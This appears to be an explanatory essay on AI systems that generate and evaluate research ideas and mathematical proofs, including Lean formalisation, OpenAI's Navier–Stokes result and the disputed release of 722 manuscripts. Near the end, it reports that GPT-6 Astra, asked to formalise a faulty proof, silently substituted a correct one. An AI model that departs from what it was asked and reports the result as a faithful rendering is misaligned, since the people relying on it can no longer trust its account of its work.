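The correlation between an idea's overall rating before and after the work was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. With so few projects, the figure for human ideas is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. If the true correlation is 0.16, the selection formula from drug discovery implies that picking the top-rated of 200 ideas gains only about 0.4 standard deviations, compared with 2.7 for a perfect evaluator.

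Noise in the ratings also makes the measured correlation between early and later ratings lower than the true one. If 30 per cent of the variation in early ratings and 60 per cent of the variation in later ones reflected real differences between ideas, a true correlation of 0.5 would be measured as 0.5 × √(0.3 × 0.6), or about 0.2. More reviewers per idea would reduce this noise, but would not correct a mistake that most reviewers share, such as assuming that an unfamiliar method will work.

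The average of a hundred expert reviews is precise, so we can be fairly confident that experts found the AI ideas more novel. But two or three reviews of a single proposal are weak grounds for spending months on it. Ratings given after the experiments deserve more weight because the reviewers could see the results, though they are still a proxy for whether other researchers will find the work useful.

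### Predicting which of two ideas will work

Judging research ideas is much less subjective when the question is which of two methods will score higher on named benchmarks. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers and labelled the method that won on more benchmarks as the better one. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it consult papers from before June 2024, the limit of its original training data. Every test pair included at least one method published after that date.

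| Test | Pairs | Trained system | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| All published pairs | 1,585 | 77.0% | about 52% (GPT-4.1 without the extra training) |
| Selected NLP pairs | 45 | 64.4% | 48.9% (majority vote of five experts) |
| Unpublished pairs | 33 | 63.6% | none |

GPT-4.1's score of 52 per cent may slightly understate its ability to pick the better method. Each model judged every pair in both orders and got credit only if it chose the better method both times, which independent random guesses would do for only a quarter of pairs.

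The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair, much less than a researcher would spend on choosing a project. The system beat them by seven pairs out of 45. Even if we take the best expert on each topic, chosen with hindsight, the experts reached only 60 per cent.

The large test shows that the system can predict results newer than its training data, but it draws on published papers, and researchers are more likely to publish a new method if it beats the old one. A model could therefore do well by recognising which method is newer. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy was about the same whether the newer or the older method had won. They also tested 289 other surface features, such as how specialised a method sounds. Accuracy averaged 81 per cent when the feature was more prominent in the winner and 69 per cent when it was more prominent in the loser, so the system seems to rely partly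 on such features.

The unpublished pairs avoid this selection because they come from projects that, like those in the execution study, produced a result whether or not the idea worked. The system judged 21 of the 33 pairs correctly. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8 per cent of the time, so the evidence that the system can judge new ideas is encouraging but weak.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result using labels from public leaderboards. Small, specially trained models matched or beat leading general models at comparing ideas. The paper covers only NLP and does not establish whether the predictions help researchers choose better projects.

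Even a modest predictor could be useful for making a shortlist. In a knockout between eight ideas, the best one has to win three comparisons. A judge with 77 per cent accuracy in each comparison would pick it 46 per cent of the time, and one with 64 per cent accuracy would pick it 26 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for a random choice.

### A tournament of hypotheses

Google's AI co-scientist, a group of language-model agents that propose and criticise scientific hypotheses, uses a tournament to decide which ones to develop. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) describes a ranking agent that compares hypotheses in pairs and gives each an Elo rating, as in chess. It usually pairs similar hypotheses and prioritises new and highly ranked ones. The agent compares the leading hypotheses through a debate of several rounds, and lower-ranked ones in a single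 round.

Suppose hypothesis A has a rating of 1,300 and B has 1,200. The Elo formula gives A a probability of

1 / (1 + 10^((1,200 − 1,300)/400)),

or 64 per cent, of winning. If at most 32 points can change hands, A gains about 12 points for a win, but B gains about 20 for an upset. After many matches the ratings settle, and the system uses them to decide which hypotheses to refine in the next round.

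The method assumes that the winning hypothesis in a debate is more likely to be right. Repeating the matches averages out random errors, but not a consistent preference for, say, elegant explanations. In *DiscoveryRSI*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a similar rating but warn that it does not give the probability that a hypothesis is true.

The co-scientist's best-known outside check came from microbiologists at Imperial College London, who had worked out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria but had not yet published the answer. Given the question, the system ranked the same explanation first: the DNA uses tails from different viruses to enter different bacteria. Earlier papers already contained parts of the answer, so the system had to combine known facts. Other suggestions, including drugs for leukaemia, did well in laboratory tests. But as Si and colleagues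 point out, studies of this kind have tested only one or two ideas each, which is too few to estimate how often the top-ranked idea is right.

An easier check is whether a system's hypotheses resemble later research. Zhong and colleagues linked 6.3 per cent of their system's life sciences hypotheses to papers published after its training data ended, compared with 2.5 per cent for GPT-6 and 2.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5. A link shows that other scientists thought the question was worth studying, but not that the hypothesis is correct. The test also can't identify good ideas that nobody else has had.

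### Following surprise

AutoDiscovery, from the Allen Institute for AI and its collaborators, looks for results that change a model's mind. It starts with a dataset and no particular question, then repeats these steps:

1. Propose a hypothesis about the data.
2. Ask a language model how likely the hypothesis is.
3. Write and run a program that tests it.
4. Show the model the result and ask again.
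5. Reward the hypothesis according to how much the model's belief changed, and use the rewards to decide which line of enquiry to extend.

The reward is called Bayesian surprise. In its simplest form, if the probability of the hypothesis moves from p to q, the surprise in bits is

q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Raising the probability the model assigns to a hypothesis from 20 to 90 per cent scores 1.65 bits, while raising it from 90 to 95 per cent scores only 0.02. The search therefore moves away from hypotheses that only confirm what the model already rated as likely.

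Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) tested AutoDiscovery on 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics. With the same budget, it found 5 to 29 per cent more results that surprised the model than competing methods did. AutoDiscovery was designed to find such results, so human judgement is a more useful check. Human experts also found two thirds of its discoveries surprising.

The method depends on the model's initial beliefs being reasonable and the analysis being correct. A program that mixes up two columns might find that smokers live longer, which would earn a very large reward. A search for surprise will tend to collect such mistakes. A false pattern in a small dataset can be just as surprising, so someone needs to test the discoveries on new data.

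*SHELDON* (Joshi, Shethia and Lam, 2026) uses surprising observations differently. The system records its hypotheses and observations separately, and looks for observations that none of the hypotheses explain. These become starting points for new hypotheses, as Mercury's orbit did for physicists. Removing the record of observations lowered accuracy by 14 points on a test of medical diagnosis and by 13 points on a test of finding faults in computer systems. Both tests have known answers, so they cannot show how well the approach works on open questions.

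### Finding one ingredient at a time

*MOOSE-Star* (2026) treats a new hypothesis as a known problem combined with a few inspirations, which are ideas from other papers. One could describe Einstein's theory of gravity this way, with the mathematics Grossmann found as one inspiration. If a hypothesis needs three inspirations from a library of a million papers, there are 10^18 ordered combinations.

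MOOSE-Star looks for one inspiration at a time. It starts with the background b, finds a paper i₁ that seems relevant, and uses it to write a partial hypothesis h₁. It then uses b and h₁ to look for the second paper, and so on. This splits the probability of the complete hypothesis into a product of smaller steps:

P(h | b) ≈ ∏ P(iⱼ | b, hⱼ₋₁) × P(hⱼ | b, hⱼ₋₁, iⱼ).

In each step, the first factor covers finding the next paper, and the second covers combining it with the hypothesis so far. Three passes through the library require three million comparisons, so the number of comparisons grows linearly with the number of inspirations instead of exponentially.

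Arranging the library as a tree of topics can further reduce the number of comparisons. With ten branches at every level, six levels are enough for a million papers. In the best case, the system compares 60 branches per inspiration, or 180 for all three, and the number of comparisons grows only with the logarithm of the size of the library.

The reduction in search depends on the same kind of feedback as Simon's safe. Each inspiration has to look promising before the system has found the others, so two papers that are useful only together might never score highly. The tree adds another risk, because a wrong choice excludes every paper on the correct branch. A system that makes each of the 18 choices correctly 95 per cent of the time finds all three papers only 40 per cent of the time, unless it goes back and tries other branches.

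The main test checks whether the system can recover hypotheses from published papers. The system kept improving with more computing time, while brute-force sampling stalled on hypotheses that needed several inspirations. This supports the claim about how much computation the search needs, but it is weaker evidence about new hypotheses, because somebody has already shown that the ideas combined in a published paper fit together.

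### Good ideas with bad execution

Even an experiment may not settle whether an idea is good, because the result also depends on how well the idea is carried out. Suppose one idea could improve a program by 10 points and another by 6. If one team achieves 40 per cent of the first idea's potential and another team achieves 90 per cent of the second's, the improvements are 4 and 5.4 points, and the worse idea scores higher. Juneja, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery*, argue that automated research systems often pursue the worse idea because they choose what to develop by score alone.

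The ARTS system divides the work between two models. A "scientist" chooses which earlier experiment to build on and what to try next, and an "executor" writes and runs the code. Before choosing, the scientist can read the code and logs of earlier experiments to find out why they scored as they did.

One task was to classify recordings of brain activity, where lower scores are better. The first attempt scored 0.557, and two variations did worse, at 0.702 and 0.565. AIRA, a competing system that relies on scores, abandoned this approach, and two of its later attempts scored 4.08 and 9.43. ARTS found from the logs that both variations had still been improving when training stopped. It kept the approach and eventually reached 0.467.

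Juneja and colleagues report that ARTS did best on 16 of 22 tasks, including some ties. To measure how much execution matters, they changed only the executor. This raised the score on a language-modelling task from 0.20 to 0.72, on a scale where 0 is the starting program's score and 1 is the best human result. A system that judged the scientist's ideas by the lower score would have underrated them.

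A searcher who reads the logs may keep blaming the execution and never give up a bad idea. Einstein had reasonable grounds for keeping his *Entwurf* theory when it failed to explain Mercury's orbit, but the theory was wrong. In ARTS's tasks, an automatic score limits the harm, because a bad idea will not produce a good program however long the scientist defends it.

Carrying out the same idea several times is another way to separate the idea from its implementation. In *CodeScientist* (Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), a system carried out each of 50 ideas five times from the same plan. The code, and whether it worked at all, varied greatly between runs. In the Stanford study, only one person carried out each idea, so some of the variation in the final ratings must reflect that person's skill or luck.

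Testing an idea several times helps only if someone looks at all the runs. CodeScientist marked an idea for inspection if at least one of its five runs gave an interesting result. If a worthless idea has a 10 per cent chance of looking interesting in a single run, it has a 41 per cent chance of doing so at least once in five. The system marked 19 ideas. Jansen and colleagues judged six of them at least minimally sound and new, after outside reviews, inspection of the code and attempts to repeat the results. A human expert had chosen the 50 ideas tested from a sample of about 2,000 and added brief advice, so six out of 50 would be too optimistic an estimate of the system's success rate when working alone.

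## Machine-made proofs too long or too many to read

A mathematical idea needs no experiment, because a proof contains all the evidence for its conclusion. If someone writes the proof in a formal language, a computer can check every step, however many there are. Mathematics therefore has an exact way to evaluate finished proofs, but this check does not show how to find a proof or help people understand it afterwards.

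### Finding a proof and checking one

A chess player usually has a few dozen legal moves, but a mathematician can introduce any number, function or intermediate claim at any step, so the options are unlimited. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes depends on one such choice. Given any finite list of primes, Euclid multiplies them together and adds 1. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so its prime factors must be missing from the list. For 2, 3 and 5 the result is 31, which is a new prime. Neither the product nor the added 1 appears in the theorem's statement, so someone had to think of them, but a reader who is shown them can check the argument in a minute.

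Mathlib, the main library for the proof assistant Lean, contains more than 200,000 theorems. Even if every step of a proof had to use one of them, there would be about 10^106 possible sequences of 20 steps, though checking any one sequence would mean checking only 20 steps.

A program could also list every possible proof in order of length and check each in turn. It would eventually find a proof of any provable statement. But however long it ran without finding one, we would not know whether the statement had no proof or just a longer one.

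### How Lean checks a proof

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. This is a complete Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_sum (a b m n : Nat)
    (ha : a = 2 * m) (hb : b = 2 * n) :
    a + b = 2 * (m + n) := by
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first line introduces four whole numbers. The second gives two assumptions, named ha and hb, which make a and b even. The third is the claim. The last line is the proof, in which the command rw ("rewrite") replaces an expression with an equal one three times:

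1. Using ha, the claim becomes 2m + b = 2(m + n).
2. Using hb, it becomes 2m + 2n = 2(m + n).
3. Using a library theorem about multiplying out brackets, it becomes 2m + 2n = 2m + 2n, which Lean accepts.

If we change the claim to a + b = 2(m × n), Lean stops at the third step because there is no sum in brackets to multiply out. The changed claim is false, since a + b is 4 and 2(m × n) is 2 when m and n are both 1.

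Commands like rw are shortcuts that generate a much more detailed proof, which a small program called the kernel checks against the basic rules of logic. A bug in a command or nonsense from a language model cannot get a false theorem past a correct kernel. There are independent versions of the kernel, so users don't have to rely on just one. They also need to check that the proof adds no assumptions of its own and does not contain the word "sorry", which Lean accepts as a placeholder for a missing step.

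### Proofs that referees could not finish

Long computer proofs worried mathematicians well before language models. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and used a computer to check each one. Many mathematicians disliked a proof that nobody could check by hand, although in the nineteenth century a handwritten proof of the theorem was accepted for eleven years before someone found a mistake. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the theorem in the proof assistant Coq.

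Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74 per cent. The proof combined about 250 pages of argument with a large amount of computation. Twelve referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct but could not certify all of the computation. Hales responded by organising a formal proof, which his team finished in 2014 after about eleven years.

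The longest of these early proofs concerns Pythagorean triples, such as 3, 4 and 5, where 3² + 4² = 5². In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that the whole numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured red and blue so that no triple is all one colour, but the numbers up to 7,825 cannot. A list of 7,824 colours is enough to prove the first part. To prove the second, their program had to rule out about 10^2,355 colourings. It excluded huge groups of them at once, but the proof still took up 200 terabytes. A separate program checked the proof, which would take a person about 190,000 years to read at 2,000 characters a minute without stopping.

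Mathematicians can dispute a proof even when no computer was involved. The abc conjecture is about sums a + b = c in which the three numbers have no common factor. For each sum, r is the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. Usually c is smaller than r. For 5 + 16 = 21, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, so r is 210. But for 1 + 8 = 9, r is only 6. The conjecture is that for any fixed exponent k greater than 1, however close to 1, c is greater than r^k in only finitely many sums.

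In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted a proof of about 500 pages, using a theory he had developed largely alone. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week discussing it with him in 2018 and concluded that one step does not follow. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory. His own institute's journal published the papers in 2021, but many specialists remain unconvinced. The two sides disagree about a step they can both identify, whereas Hales's referees had no particular error in mind. To formalise the proof, someone would have to write out that step in enough detail for a program to accept it.

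### How AlphaProof chooses its steps

DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in 2024, applies AlphaZero's approach to Lean. A position is the list of claims still to be proved, a move is a Lean command, and the network estimates how many more commands the proof will need. Lean either rejects each command or returns what remains to be proved.

Unlike a chess move, a command can split one claim into several, all of which need proofs. AlphaProof scores a split by the claim with the most estimated steps left. If one command leaves a single claim with an estimated six steps left, and another leaves two claims with two and nine, the search will favour the first command, because six is less than nine.

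Lean's response gives much less information than the click in Simon's safe. Lean confirms only that a step is valid, and countless valid steps, such as adding zero to both sides of an equation, bring the proof no closer. Only the network's estimate suggests whether a step makes progress. As with checkers, a bad estimate can slow the search but cannot lead to a false proof.

A language model translated about a million written problems into some 80 million formal statements for training AlphaProof. Many translations were inaccurate, but this did little harm because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statements. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, people translated the problems by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the six, and a companion program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough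 in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reports that this was enough for a silver medal. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

A year later, The Decoder reports, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six new problems within the contest's time limits. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without Lean, and former medallists graded them. Language models could therefore find difficult proofs without a formal check at every step, but people then had to read them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) presented attempts at ten research-level problems and acknowledged that they were hard to verify without expert review.

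Systems from 2026 deal with this problem in two ways. One is to have language models write proofs directly in Lean, as Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues do for open problems in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, because the models' informal reasoning is unreliable. The other is to find a written proof first and formalise it later. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a version of GPT-6 Astra found ten arguments, people used the model to prepare them for publication, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each. Finding all ten would have cost an outside user about $2,000 in computing.

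### The Navier–Stokes claim

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a much more famous result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of a fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − νΔu + ∇p = f, ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (how thick the fluid is) and f an outside force, such as the push of a propeller. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a proof either that smooth solutions always exist or that they can break down.

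Under OpenAI's theorem, as described in *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026), for every positive viscosity there is a smooth force, confined to a bounded region and a limited time, that makes a fluid initially at rest reach unlimited speed by time 1 while its energy stays finite. This fits the two of the four statements in the Clay Institute's official description of the problem that allow a force. It doesn't settle the case without a force, which *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes as what most people mean by the problem.

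The theorem is hard because the force must be smooth. Anyone can write down a flow whose speed becomes infinite, substitute it into the left-hand side of the equation and define f as the result, but this force will normally become infinite too.

Lei and Ren (2026) explain in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* how the proof avoids this. The proof starts with a vortex that shrinks as it speeds up, which requires a force that becomes infinite. It then adds rapid ripples to the flow. The average of cos θ is zero but the average of its square is one half, so ripples of this form can carry momentum without changing the average velocity. The right ripples cancel the worst part of the force and leave smaller errors. Further corrections reduce these errors, and after infinitely many corrections the remaining force is smooth. The speed still grows at least as fast as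 a constant times (1 − t)^(−(1+δ)/2), where δ is a small positive number. Each time the time left before blowup shrinks a hundredfold, this lower limit rises slightly more than tenfold.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how separate groups of AI agents tried to prove either that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations always stay smooth or that they can break down. About a hundred agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI's researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was promising, so they moved more agents onto it and gave them the solution to the related problem. They also had another program collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. A group of about 10,000 agents had a proof 88 hours after the start, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise it. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI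 puts the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

Quanta Magazine reports that the agents' work relied heavily on a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, although Lei and Ren's comparison suggests that the final mechanism is different. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on closely related equations with AI systems, allege that OpenAI benefited from their unpublished work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw it, but says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

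Lean accepted the proof before it was announced. The written version has 166 pages, and in September Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* quoted the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink as saying he didn't think any person had completely verified it. The Clay Institute called the problem "apparently" solved, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, and the institute's rules require a long review. By November, Lei and Ren had published a two-part account of the proof. They claim no original mathematics, but they changed and simplified several steps, which would be difficult without following the argument closely. Their account is good evidence that the written approach works, though it isn't a completed peer review, and they used AI tools to draft and polish *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes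 with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026).

Other specialists are already building on the result. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) studies flows that share the result's main features when the force is analytic, a stricter condition than smoothness. Zero is an analytic force, so this work is also relevant to the unforced problem.

### When the Lean proof differs from the written one

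A Lean proof of the final theorem does not show that the written proof is correct. For example, in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to formalise a faulty proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. Astra instead used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid Lean proof.

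A Lean proof can depart from the original proof whenever a system keeps revising it until Lean accepts it, because Lean doesn't compare the two. Bastounis and colleagues found two places where OpenAI's Lean proof differs from its paper. The first is a lemma that bounds the size of a function's first m derivatives. It needs m + 4 derivatives of another function in the paper, but m + 5 in the Lean version. In the second, the paper and the Lean version prove different inequalities by different methods.

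The extra derivative probably doesn't affect the theorem, because the functions involved are smooth, with derivatives of every order. But a mathematician who applied the paper's lemma to a less smooth function would be relying on something Lean had not checked. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

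Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can resolve every ambiguity in written mathematics, so automatic translation can never be completely reliable. Because this claim concerns the worst case, people can still compare a particular paper with its Lean version. Bastounis and colleagues did this, and they describe the work as delicate and very time-consuming.

### Seven hundred and twenty-two manuscripts

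On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts at once, written mostly by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came out of an evaluation that used about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important open question about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. The model's success rate can't be calculated by dividing 372 by 4,000, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough.

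The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them, and that the other two depended on it. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI revised another fourteen, in some cases to repair a proof.

At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still put the share of main results with Lean proofs at about 42 per cent. With one main result per family, about 216 main results have no Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain possibly serious errors. Even a low error rate matters when results depend on one another, as the three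 withdrawn manuscripts did.

Checking the rest could take people years of work. *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)* (Bañuelos, 2026) describes how Constantin Kogler and a colleague spent ten days understanding and rewriting a proof that GPT-6 Astra had found in September. At that rate, two people working on each of the 216 results would spend a combined 4,320 working days, or about 20 years of work for one person. Many specialists can work at once, and checking a proof may take less time than rewriting it. But only a few people may know a particular subject well enough, and they have their own research to do.

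Poor writing makes the proofs slower to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts "AI slop", Infobae reports, while Hector Pasten in Chile found that those he looked at cited other mathematicians better. Melissa Lee of Monash University writes in Superinteressante's *Matematicalipse* that a senior colleague could not follow the paper on one of his own favourite problems. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the best-known results, and its answer described the paper as a serious hallucination. That is weak evidence against the result, since language models can also misjudge proofs.

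OpenAI handled the further results it announced on 26 October differently. It asked three specialists to examine a claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that any method for solving a certain kind of logical puzzle needs, in the worst case, time that grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. Inc. Russia notes that two of the three had helped to formulate the hypothesis in 1999. OpenAI also claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics, is logically sound. According to Hindustan Times, the proof runs to 1,147 pages, and a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced it is correct before releasing it.

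| Claim | Material OpenAI released | Checking by people, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with a force | Written proof and Lean proof | Detailed account by Lei and Ren; Clay Institute review pending |
| The 372 families | Written proofs, with Lean for about 42 per cent of main results | Three manuscripts withdrawn and at least fourteen revised |
| Exponential time hypothesis is false | Written proof and Lean proof | Three specialists coordinating a review |
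| Kakeya conjecture (on sets that contain a line segment in every direction) | Written proof | Open to anyone |
| Yang–Mills theory exists | None | Committee of five physicists |

OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to release the October manuscripts, but Mediafax reports that the group does not regard its involvement as validation.

### What a formal check leaves to people

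Lean can check whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to decide whether the statement means what they intended. This is easy to get wrong. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0 and the familiar rule a − b + b = a is false. Leaving out a condition can do more damage. If the formal Navier–Stokes theorem did not require the force to be smooth, it would be easy to prove, and Lean would accept the proof.

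Checking the statement is much less work than checking the proof, because a reader only has to read the theorem and the definitions it uses. Readers can also test a definition on familiar cases. For example, a formal definition of "smooth" should include the sine function and exclude the absolute value function, which has a corner at zero.

A theorem can be correctly stated and proved and still not be worth knowing. Lean will accept a proof that 123,456 + 1 = 123,457, for example. Some of the questions in the October release were so specific that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them and suggested, according to Infobae, that the model had posed them itself. A system that chooses its own questions can produce any number of correct theorems, so the number it proves is a poor measure of progress. Lean also does not check whether an idea is new. Experts told Scientific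 American that, among OpenAI's ten earlier results, two of the most exciting used existing ideas without proper credit.

An explanation is the hardest thing to get from a formal proof. The proof about Pythagorean triples shows that the limit is 7,825, but the only known reason is that every colouring fails. The Navier–Stokes proof is much easier to learn from. Its central idea, that ripples can carry momentum while averaging to zero, takes a few sentences to explain, and a mathematician could try it on other equations.

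Bañuelos reports that more than twenty winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, have signed a declaration warning against solutions detached from human understanding. Bañuelos also reports that Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, compares a published solution to a film spoiler, because people cannot explore a problem as richly once they know that a solution exists. Kogler's experience is more encouraging, since he says his own version of the proof is much better than OpenAI's. But knowing that a theorem is true doesn't guarantee that anyone will find a proof people can follow. For decades after Appel and Haken's computer proof of the four-colour theorem, mathematicians looked for one they could check by hand, and found only shorter computer proofs.

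## Whether machines could reach results that people cannot check

Nobody could read the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples, but a separate program checked it. A more powerful machine might produce a cure, a plan or a theory that people could neither understand nor check. Such results should arguably be rare, because a machine that can't use brute force has to rely on ideas, and people can learn ideas.

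### The exchange under Manheim's post

The argument comes from a discussion on the forum LessWrong. The researcher David Manheim had asked whether some creations are beyond the reach of human minds. He wrote that AlphaZero plays strange chess, but people can still follow most of it, and that a city designed by a far more intelligent machine would have to make sense to the people living in it. He was less sure about other fields.

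Gwern Branwen replied by citing endgame tables, whose best moves he thinks have no explanation. Manheim answered that exhaustive search produced those tables, and that no machine could search possible virus designs the same way. But if intuitions like the one behind AlphaGo's move 37 are common, a machine could use them to do things people cannot understand.

Another user, samuelshadrach, in *All of samuelshadrach's Comments + Replies*, started from the same fact about exponential spaces and reached a more hopeful conclusion. His argument has five steps:

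1. The number of possible discoveries is exponentially large.
2. No searcher can try them all.
3. Every major step therefore needs a good heuristic or model.
4. People can understand such a heuristic or model if someone explains it.
5. A lot of very powerful technology is therefore within human comprehension.

He never states the fourth step, but his argument depends on it, and he and Manheim disagree about it. His conclusion is also modest, since he agrees that some technology may be beyond us and adds that a machine would have to want to explain its work.

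### Discoveries without a heuristic

The second premise holds for long candidates, but brute force can work surprisingly well among short ones. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram recalls looking for the simplest set of axioms for basic logic. The simplest known set used nine operations. In 2000 he had a computer list the possibilities systematically and found a single axiom with six operations, which he then proved correct with an automated theorem prover. He writes that he could never have constructed it himself.

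The third premise leaves out feedback. Evolution has no model of the world and cannot look ahead, yet it produced the human brain by keeping small changes that helped. In the 1990s the engineer Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to make a chip tell two tones apart. The circuit worked, but Thompson could not fully explain how. Some of its parts had no wired connection to the output, yet the circuit did worse when he disabled them. A search that gets feedback on small steps can therefore produce something useful that isn't based on any idea a person could learn.

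Exponentially large search spaces are also less of an obstacle than the first two premises suggest, because a good approximation is often enough, as it was for the travelling salesman problem. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who remarks that machines could outdo us simply by having better imperfect heuristics.

### Heuristics that nobody can explain

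The fourth premise is the weakest. A heuristic only has to be right often enough to make the search practical, and people don't have to be able to explain it. Most of us recognise a friend's face at once but cannot say how. The chemists who supplied DENDRAL's rules could put them into words, but a network of millions of numbers guides AlphaZero's search.

However, people may understand a discovery even if they can't understand the heuristic that led to it. Nobody knows in detail why a language model suggested the winning program for the eight-dimensional cap set, but mathematicians could read the program and learn from it. So the conclusion could be true of many discoveries even though the fourth premise is false.

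A better reason to expect this is that a description of the search space can be far shorter than a list of every case and still be too long for a person to understand. Search without brute force works only where the space has some regularity, and that regularity is what makes a shorter description possible. Suppose a heuristic summarises 10^60 cases in a billion numbers. A person reading one number a second would take 32 years to finish and would probably understand none of it.

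Gwern imagines an ant with billions of years and galaxies of notebooks. The ant could perhaps understand human civilisation, but the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than in the ant. People also work with notebooks, and with one another. If a result takes 100,000 hours to explain, one person would need about 50 working years to learn it. A hundred specialists could finish in six months, but only if the explanation divides into parts that people can learn separately.

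A machine's results may also be hard to check because they are stated in unfamiliar terms. *Artificial intelligence for science* (2024) argues that people usually give discovery programs the building blocks of the final theory, and that finding the right building blocks and the right goal is the harder problem. BACON, for example, received columns headed "distance" and "period". When people choose the quantities, the resulting law is in terms they already know. A machine that chose its own quantities might find a law about ones that people have no names for.

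Sometimes people can explain a result only after it has been found. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* notes that experts may have to figure out how a drug works after a machine-learning system has helped to find it. Doctors have long used drugs that no one could yet explain. Aspirin had been on sale for about seventy years when John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain.

### Teaching someone from the sixteenth century

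samuelshadrach supports his conclusion with a comparison. Someone from the sixteenth century, who knew about guns but not about Newton's laws, could learn how a nuclear bomb works. In the same way, we could probably learn how a cure for ageing works if someone taught us. Another commenter objected that the average person in 1600 was illiterate and could barely add. He answered with a test: find an illiterate and superstitious person today and pay for their education up to university level. History has run something similar on a large scale, since most people alive today have illiterate ancestors only a few generations back.

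Manheim replied that the comparison assumes what it should prove. Engineers design a bomb, and each of its parts has a purpose. A machine's cure for ageing might look more like a random series of actions that happens to work.

People discovered everything that teachers have successfully taught, so it had to be something a person could understand. Successful teaching therefore cannot show how much of what machines might find people could understand. Discoveries by machines are better evidence, but so far that evidence is mixed. Grandmasters seem to have learned something from AlphaZero's puzzles, but nobody has explained the slow middle part of the two-bishop ending.

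samuelshadrach thinks that 500 years of progress would probably remain within our comprehension, though he allows that acceleration might put the society of 2500 beyond us. He also warns against taking much comfort from this. If Britain in the sixteenth century had to fight the United States of today, it would not help the British that someone could in principle explain the bomb to them. They would need textbooks and years of study, and a day's visit to a nuclear plant would teach them very little.

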